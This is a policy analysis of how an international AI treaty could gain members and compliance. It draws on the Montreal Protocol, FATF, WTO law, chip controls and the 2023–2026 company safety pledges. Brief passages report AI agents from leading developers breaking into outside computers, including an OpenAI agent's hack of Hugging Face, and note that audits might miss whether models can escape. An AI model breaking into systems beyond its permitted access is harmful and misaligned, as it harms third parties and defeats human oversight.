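### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 came close to this. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only once at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it, so it was bound to cover most of that consumption from its first day, in January 1989. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on shares of the world's AI chips.

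UNEP's *Article 4*, which contains the treaty's rules on trade with non-parties, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to agree on a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-parties. They could not give new subsidies or aid for exporting CFC factories to non-parties.

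These bans were credible because they protected the members' own industries. If CFC production had moved to countries outside the treaty, members would have lost business without saving the ozone layer. Barrett argues that the threat was enough to change governments' behaviour and that members never had to carry it out.

Two provisions of Article 4 would be useful in an AI treaty. The first lets members exempt a non-party that proves it is following the rules. An AI treaty would need a similar exemption for Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced AI chips but cannot join most treaties because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The second treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. If an AI treaty did the same for new limits on training, a member that did not accept them would face some of the penalties for outsiders.

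The treaty also offered rewards to poorer countries. It gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the poorer countries' costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. Barrett reports that rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and most of western Europe ratified the treaty in 1988. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. By September 2009 every UN member had joined.

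It is hard to say how much of this the trade threat explains. In a book on the treaty's trade provisions, Duncan Brack concludes that they helped significantly to attract members. But he also found that the negotiators later disagreed about the provisions' purpose. Some thought they were meant mainly to increase membership, while others thought they were meant to stop factories from moving abroad and that wider membership was a side effect.

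China and India both joined after the import ban and the fund had begun, so the dates do not show which of the two influenced them. South Korea is better evidence that the trade threat mattered. It exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, did not use the fund, and joined in February 1992 as members were preparing to ban such products from non-parties. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, find that countries ratified the treaty's later amendments faster when they were opening up to trade. This is consistent with trade influencing ratification, but does not isolate the effect of the bans.

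The treaty also addressed an easier problem than an AI treaty would. Barrett points out that CFC substitutes were fairly cheap and that CFC makers were well placed to sell them. A frontier developer has no comparable substitute to sell if a treaty stops it from training larger models.

### Climate clubs

William Nordhaus, an American economist, tested a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his proposed club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all goods from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. A small tariff can benefit a large economy that imposes it, because foreign sellers absorb part of it by cutting their prices. This partly solves the problem of penalties hurting the countries that impose them.

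Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, with tariffs from 0% to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions did very little to cut emissions. Fairly low tariffs were enough to get most regions to join when the carbon price was $50 or less, but participation was much harder to achieve at $100. The more a club requires of its members, therefore, the higher its tariff must be. A 3% tariff might persuade a government to require safety tests, but probably not to give up a lead in AI.

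### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, penalises outsiders even though it is not based on a treaty. In 2000 it named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands, and it later added eight more. It could not fine them, but it asked its members to make their banks examine business with the listed places more closely, which made that business slower and more expensive. By October 2006 all 23 had done enough to get off the list.

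FATF now has a blacklist for the worst cases and a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses. Grey-listing is formally only a warning, but the penalty is severe. In 2021, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that it reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Each bank loses little by avoiding a small, risky market.

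*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but adds that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. A government can pass the required laws and barely use them, and the same could happen with AI. FATF's blacklisting of North Korea has also failed to make it comply, presumably because it was already cut off from most foreign banks.

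### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Trager and colleagues want a similar system for civilian AI. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, rather than companies, that met them. To qualify, a state might have to license three things:

- training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations
- the companies that carry them out
- data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips

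The state would also have to show that it could enforce its licences. National regulators would inspect the developers in their own country, so foreign officials would not see most technical secrets. A small country could ask the organisation to do the monitoring, but it would still have to punish violations itself.

Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting chips and AI models there. Even a careful developer in an uncertified country could lose its foreign customers and chip supply because its government stayed out, so it would have a strong reason to lobby its government to join.

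Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could depend on imposing these restrictions. This would discourage members from leaving each other to impose the penalties. In the ten-state example, a member that tried to save the 0.2 would become an outsider and face the penalty itself. But if a large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading AI with it or lose their own certificates, and several might prefer to leave too or weaken the rule. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

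The import ban would also be hard to apply. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, and experts concluded that this was not feasible. AI raises the same problem, because a car contains no trace of the model that helped design it. An AI treaty's members could more easily ban companies from selling access to uncertified models, though people could still download open-weight ones.

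### The 2025 draft's measures against non-parties

MIRI, the American non-profit, proposes much harsher treatment in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The drafters believe a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but ignored everyone else, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

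| Who it applies to | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Every non-party | Deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| A state that appears to be developing superintelligence | Restrict trade, impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council |
| The same state, as a last resort | Sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force |

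In an emergency, members could go straight to the last step if they had credible evidence. Their action would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat had ended, and they would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why.

The draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its training limit of 10²⁴ operations without permission is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. A non-party could therefore in principle face an attack for training a model no more capable than ones that people around the world already use.

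A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips, so it would have little hardware left for training AI. The drafters say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips, and the other members would then have to decide whether to take them by force.

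The draft treaty justifies attacks as self-defence, but it could not loosen the UN Charter's limits on force, because the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks, as the draft requires, but they could not waive a non-party's rights.

### Sharing the benefits

Rewards, like penalties, can persuade states to join a treaty. Suppose the ten states use no penalties, but three of them are committed to the treaty regardless of what the others do. Each of the other seven would get 15 in a treaty of all ten and 18 as the only outsider, so a payment of just over 3 would persuade it to join. Paying all seven would cost each committed state about 7, leaving it with about 8, compared with 1 when only three states take part. It would be hard to keep the three committed, however, because each would do even better by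 leaving and asking to be paid to return.

In a post, MIRI's governance team proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters for useful, safe work. Poorer members would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of monitoring costs. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology. These offers could matter a lot to a country with few chips and no frontier developer.

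Members should share resources in a form they can easily take back. Canada supplied India with a reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test, in 1974. A country that receives AI chips could likewise use them for something other than the agreed purpose, or leave the treaty and keep them. If the country uses chips in another member's data centre, the host can see more of what it is doing and can cut off its access. But the country then depends on the host, which it may have hoped to avoid.

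Shared computing would not persuade the United States or China to join, because they would supply most of it. Each would be more likely to join to restrain the other and to get help keeping everyone else from catching up.

### Who could exclude the United States or China?

If one of the ten states resembled the United States or China and had to give up 12 instead of 5, joining would leave it 10 worse off after counting its own benefit. The other nine could together impose a penalty of only 6.3, so it would stay out. They would still have reason to keep their treaty, but the treaty would not cover the state whose restraint they most wanted.

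A large outsider can also retaliate. In 2012 the EU began charging all airlines for their emissions on flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the charge on flights to and from other continents.

Something similar happened to the global minimum tax on companies that more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021. One of its rules lets members tax a foreign company's profits if other governments tax them too lightly. In 2025, after Congress drafted a retaliatory tax, the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies.

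The United States sometimes gives in to threats of trade retaliation. Barrett describes how the EU won a WTO case against American steel tariffs and threatened tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to begin. But steel tariffs were much easier to give up than a lead in AI would be.

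In *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, Shepherd (2014) suggested using trade rules against non-parties to broaden American participation in the next climate agreement. The 2015 Paris Agreement contains no such rules, and the United States has left it twice. No one can know whether trade penalties would have kept the country in or started a trade war.

The current US administration prefers AI companies to regulate themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms for technology leaders at the White House on September 29 as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. A coalition could change that policy only by making it very expensive, and most of the countries able to do so rely on American military protection.

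China has fewer allies, but excluding it is also difficult. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it despite Ukraine's repeated requests. FATF's members, which include China and India, decide by consensus. An AI organisation would have the same problem if its members included friends of the state it wanted to penalise.

### What trade law permits

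WTO rules generally prohibit bans on other members' goods, but make exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. A measure under the health exception must be necessary and must not discriminate arbitrarily. Whether it is necessary depends partly on whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. Trager and colleagues think that AI controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass these tests if they were effective. They note that how far trade law covers AI is debatable.

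An AI coalition that restricts trade with outsiders should invite them to negotiate and exempt those with equivalent rules, as the Montreal Protocol does. A WTO dispute over shrimp shows why both steps matter. The United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. In 2001 they upheld a revised version that accepted equally effective methods of protection, after the United States had made real efforts to negotiate.

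A penalty is harder to defend the further it extends beyond AI. A tariff on shoes from a country outside the treaty lacks the obvious connection to safety that a ban on untested models has. Nordhaus recognised this problem and proposed changing trade law to allow his climate tariffs.

Governments would probably defend chip controls under the WTO's security exception. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review the use of this exception, but the United States insists that each country may judge its own security interests. A losing government can also block a ruling while the WTO has no working appeals body. Retaliation is therefore likely to restrain a coalition more than trade law does.

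### Do chip controls still have much effect?

A state that can make good enough chips has little reason to join a treaty to get them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the early results were mixed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which were designed to comply with the first version of the rules. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the same year that the company's problem was the chip ban rather than a lack of money.

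Weak Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 in late 2026 suggests that American chips have become less important to China. It could also mean that Beijing is pushing its companies to buy domestic chips even when they are worse. MIRI's governance team describes China's progress in replacing foreign suppliers as slow because the technology is complex. That view was reasonable in 2025, but a treaty that relied on it for ten years would be risky.

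Better algorithms also make a fixed supply of chips more useful. The 2025 draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years an outsider could do with the same chips what would have taken 81 times as many at the start (3⁴ = 81). MIRI's team replies that chips wear out and become obsolete, but this is unlikely to offset such a rapid gain. This is one reason the draft also bans research into better algorithms.

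Trager and colleagues would let China earn access to chips through certification, which the current controls do not allow. But they expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for access, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. If China met every standard and the United States still refused to sell it chips, China would have gained little by complying. A treaty that guaranteed certified states a minimum supply would be more attractive.

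Chip controls would be much more effective if the United States and China applied them together, because other countries would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips. If China stayed outside the treaty, it could undermine the controls by selling its own chips to other outsiders. Denying chips is therefore a promising way for the two powers to get other countries to join, but a poor way for either to force the other to join.

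### Coerced joining and legitimacy

Economic pressure does not make a treaty invalid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Some governments negotiating the convention wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning it. A state that joined an AI treaty to get chips would therefore be bound, while one that joined because members had threatened to bomb its data centres could argue that it was not.

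A legally valid treaty can still lack legitimacy, the belief that it ought to be obeyed. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it for refusing. He warns that using broad trade restrictions to enforce an unfair climate agreement might simply cause a trade war. A government pressured into joining an AI treaty might pass the required law but do little to enforce it, which other members would find harder to detect than a refusal to join.

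Giving states a say in the rules may reduce this resentment. Trager and colleagues warn that if a small club of allies sets the standards, it can act quickly, but other states may be less willing to comply. They suggest reserving some board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while giving other countries a voice.

MIRI's 2025 draft, by contrast, would initially give only the United States and China seats on its governing council, each with a veto. Other parties could propose amendments, but the council could ignore these and impose its own on every party. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of a book about superintelligence, would instead create a 15-member council, with ten elected members, that takes most decisions by majority vote. Smaller states would have more reason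 to accept this council's authority, but other members could outvote the United States and China on inspections of their data centres.

States that join an agreement under pressure do not always resent it for long. Rhode Island ratified the US constitution in 1790 under the threat of a trade ban and has stayed in the union. South Korea and other latecomers to the Montreal Protocol also stayed in it, but they had extra time to comply, and the treaty eventually set the same limits for rich and poor countries. An AI treaty that let two countries keep the most powerful models while denying chips to everyone else would be much harder to accept as fair.

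## How well treaties and company pledges have been kept

Whether a state joins a treaty out of conviction or to keep its supply of chips, the treaty still has to change what the state does. Compliance alone is poor evidence of such a change. A landlocked country, for example, would stay within a limit on battleships even without a treaty. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it.

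### What 224 studies found

The broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022). It reviewed 224 studies and classified their results by whether a treaty had the effect its drafters intended, the opposite effect, or no measurable effect. It then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

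Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on human rights, humanitarian law, the environment, security and the sea mostly did not. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes.

Enforcement provisions were the only design choice that seemed able to improve treaties outside trade and finance. This is encouraging for advocates of an AI treaty with penalties, but it does not prove that penalties cause compliance, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

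It is also unclear which group an AI treaty would belong to. A cap on training agreed between the United States and China would be a security agreement, in which each side gives something up and monitors the other. A rule that only certified countries may buy AI chips would be closer to a trade agreement, because a member that broke it would lose business quickly. Individual treaties can also differ from their group's average. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, and its members have eliminated nearly all of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls.

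### Would members have complied anyway?

Suppose 20 governments have companies that could exceed the example treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations. Ten have no plans to allow this, so they join. The other ten want larger models and stay out. A year later, all the non-members have companies over the limit, while no member does. Compliance is perfect and members differ sharply from non-members, even though the treaty hasn't changed any government's behavior.

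*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that most of the treaties states keep without much enforcement are shallow, meaning that they ask states to do little they would not have done anyway. The paper uses this selection problem to challenge international lawyers who had observed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. A deeper treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs a larger or more certain penalty. On this view, the good record of shallow treaties is almost no evidence of whether states would keep a deep one.

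Researchers later tested the selection problem on an International Monetary Fund rule. Members that accept Article VIII of the fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports, without the fund's approval. A country could belong to the fund for decades before accepting this duty, so researchers could compare members that had accepted it with those that had not. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that members that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions.

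Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the countries that accepted Article VIII already differed from the rest, partly in ways no dataset records. Using a statistical model that allowed for these hidden differences, von Stein found that the legal commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions, and that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promise. When they matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, most of the difference in behaviour remained.

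Neither method fully solves the problem, because matching accounts only for measured differences and von Stein's approach requires assumptions about unmeasured ones. For AI, the unmeasured differences would include how dangerous leaders privately think the technology is and how close their companies are to a better model. Statistics would be of little help with the United States and China anyway, because two countries are too small a sample.

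Even a treaty that attracted only states already willing to comply would have some value. Getting two-thirds of the Senate to approve a limit on American companies would be politically difficult, so ratification could give China some evidence of American intentions. But that evidence would become outdated as the government or the technology changed.

### Breaches that nobody intended

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states rarely break treaties deliberately. They said states mostly fall short because the treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money or skill to carry it out, or because the necessary changes take longer than expected. They therefore recommended clarifying rules, sharing information and helping states that are struggling. Scholars call this the managerial approach.

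Russia and the United States both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying declared stockpiles. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Penalties would probably have achieved little, because both countries had underestimated how hard and expensive it would be to destroy the weapons safely, and inspectors could see that they were making progress.

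Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators concluded that its government used sarin, a nerve agent, in an attack in 2017. The Soviet Union ratified the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

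The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites detected it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The violation was easier to challenge than a hidden one because both sides could see the building. Satellites can also detect a data centre, but they can't show what it is computing.

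An AI treaty would probably see both unintended and deliberate breaches. A small country might fail to report an incident because its regulator did not understand it, and technical help would do more good than a sanction. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations, however, can only be deliberate. The managerial approach, which favors help over sanctions, is therefore more promising for duties to test, report and share information than for a cap on training, where the gain from cheating is much larger.

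### What companies did with their 2023 and 2024 pledges

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, help users recognise AI-generated content and report what their models could and could not do.

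*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring system to rate all 16 companies on these promises, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

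These scores measure disclosure rather than compliance. A company that published nothing about protecting its model weights might have protected them well and stayed quiet, partly to avoid helping thieves, or it might have done nothing. Outsiders could not tell which, a serious failing in a public promise. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they keep such commitments.

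The selection problem also applies here. Leading developers were already testing their models before they promised to, so even full compliance would not show that the pledge had changed much.

The companies that signed up at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to set thresholds in their safety frameworks at which a model's risks became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies had joined by the Paris summit in February 2025, when the frameworks were due. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks that March.

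*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would still have scored only 52%. Most companies did not say what level of capability would make them pause development, although that was close to the central promise made in Seoul.

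A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how vague wording can make it hard to say whether a company broke a pledge. Google released the model in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, but Google said it was keeping them. The promises required transparency but did not clearly require a report on the day of release.

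A company can also rewrite its own framework. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to stop training when it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Both changes reflect a worry about rivals that also keeps states out of treaties.

Developers also did poorly in a December 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. Independent experts graded eight developers on safety. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control superhuman systems.

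Most of this record dates from 2023 to 2025, when the promises were vague and breaking them had few legal consequences. It gives little reason to rely on a treaty that lets companies police themselves, as the Council of Europe's AI convention permits. It cannot show how the same companies would behave if governments wrote a treaty's rules into criminal law.

### The White House accord of September 2026

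The next major pledge came after AI systems from several leading developers broke into outside computers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

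Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
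- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both had accepted the 2023 and 2024 pledges, so they do not object to such pledges in general. Their missing signatures matter because both companies train models and rent computing power to other developers.

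Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the pledge's text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to the state dinner for Xi the week before. The companies therefore helped write the rules they were accepting, and did so within days.

The accord for tech firms to "self-police" AI development has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, compared it to a constitution. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the text leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law later.

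It originally had no deadlines either. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on the dates below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement. The last column covers what an outsider could find out.

| Deadline | What each company promised | Could an outsider check it? |
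|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team, and its real authority would be hard to judge |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
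| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The last promise is worded more weakly than the others. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee met in March could still say that it had aimed for January. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every December deadline before any audit had been done.

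### Is the accord worth having?

The best argument for the accord is that the realistic alternative in September was probably no national commitment at all, since Congress is deadlocked on AI legislation and Trump opposes new federal rules. The accord covers fierce competitors, provides for outside auditors and board oversight, and had dates within about two months. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

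The accord's supporters disagree about how much more is needed. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the job as done. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

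Critics mostly object to who controls the checks. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that nobody has defined who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it judges, or might agree to leave the largest risks out of its report.

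Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards for auditors, but the objection is a good one. An auditor could check who can log in to a developer's servers without ever testing whether a model can escape from them. The developer would have kept its promise to hire an auditor, but the audit would have missed the kind of incident that led to the accord.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That change would be a substantial improvement, because a company can ignore an embarrassing report that only its own board has seen. Sacks answers that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

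A class action against OpenAI gives both of them some support. A legal advocacy group and a law firm filed it under California's computer fraud law over the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent. Duball reports that they argue the agent's autonomy is no defence. Existing law may well cover such incidents, but the case began only after the hack and could take years.

The history of industry self-regulation supports the critics. In the years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They suspected that the programme had attracted poor performers that wanted a better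 reputation and did not expect to be punished. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Another weakness of the accord as a model for a treaty is that no Chinese company is part of it. It could still be useful groundwork. An international inspector would need someone inside each developer who kept reliable records and someone outside who had checked them. If the auditors turn out to be good, a treaty could use them.

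### How a pledge can gain legal force

A company's voluntary promise can become enforceable without the company agreeing to anything new, most directly through consumer-protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about something that matters to them. It would have a plausible case against a company that falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls. The case would be much weaker if the company had promised to hire an auditor and not yet done so, because failing to keep a promise is not deception unless the company misled people when it made the promise or later claimed to have kept it.

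A company that breaks a public promise may get only a light penalty at first, but that penalty can turn the promise into a legal duty. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook paid no fine but accepted an order to stop misleading users and to have outsiders assess its privacy programme. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

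All this requires a regulator willing to act. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines. State attorneys general can also bring cases under their states' consumer laws, whatever the federal government prefers.

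Consumer law has already supported an international arrangement based on company pledges. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the EU if they publicly promised to follow privacy principles called Safe Harbor. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could punish a company that falsely claimed to comply. The European Court of Justice struck the arrangement down in 2015, mainly because it did not protect Europeans' data from American government surveillance. A similar deal on AI could let European regulators rely on an American developer's audited promises if they trusted the American government to punish false ones.

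A company must also not mislead investors. Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale, Duball reports. Once a company sells shares to the public, exaggerating its safety controls can lead to lawsuits from shareholders as well as complaints from customers.

A government can also write a pledge into its contracts. If the US government bought AI only from developers that had passed an external audit, a developer that lied about its audit could be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for defrauding the government. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies. A former employee brought the case and received a share of the money. Such rewards give employees a strong incentive to report false claims.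 But a developer can avoid these conditions by not selling to the government, and a government that badly wants the best model may not insist on them.

Insurance has worked well as a means of enforcement in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its plants. Joining was formally voluntary, but the industry's own insurer required membership for coverage and considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums. A federal regulator could also shut plants down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty.

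Something similar is beginning for AI. Desai describes a new scheme that combines a standard security audit with a certificate for AI agents that requires new technical tests every quarter. One of the organisations behind it, AIUC, also arranges insurance for AI agents. Insurers can price common accidents fairly well, but they have no record to use in pricing a catastrophe. A developer also may not need cover for damage that would bankrupt it anyway.

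The strongest way to give a pledge force is to write it into law later. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, did this for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. A large developer must now publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in the example treaty, but it sets no limit on training. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. For a company with billions in revenue, the fine is small compared with what it might gain by releasing a model early. California added a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International, and it could eventually help fill the gap that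 Desai identified. The EU's code of practice instead gains force by giving companies an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

A voluntary scheme can become a treaty. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a procedure under which exporters would not ship certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides to a country that had refused them. After following it voluntarily for nine years, governments knew that it worked and roughly what it cost, which made it easier to accept as law. In 1998 they adopted the Rotterdam Convention, which made the procedure binding on its parties from 2004. The United States took part in the voluntary scheme and signed the convention, but has never ratified it.

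## How constitutions were adopted over the refusal of some members

The thirteen American states declared independence from Britain in 1776, and their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, took effect in 1781. Under the Articles, Congress relied on the states for money and soldiers. It decided how much the Union needed and asked each state for a share, in demands known as requisitions. Each state had a legal duty to supply its share, but Congress could not tax anyone or punish a state that refused.

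### What the states paid

The Board of Treasury, which managed the Union's finances, reported the results to the states in a 1786 circular, now in the online archive Documenting the American South. Congress had asked the states for $11,977,062 since September 1782, and by 30 June 1786 they had paid about 29% of it. In the last two and a half years of that period, Congress had only $39,032 in coin left after paying for the civil government, and it had to pay the interest on its foreign loans from that.

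The states paid far less than 29% of some requisitions. Another table in the same archive appears to show $7,577,838 unpaid on one wartime requisition of $8 million, although South Carolina and Georgia had also sent the army supplies that nobody had yet counted. The states paid 2% of the requisition of August 1786, according to Financial History (2015).

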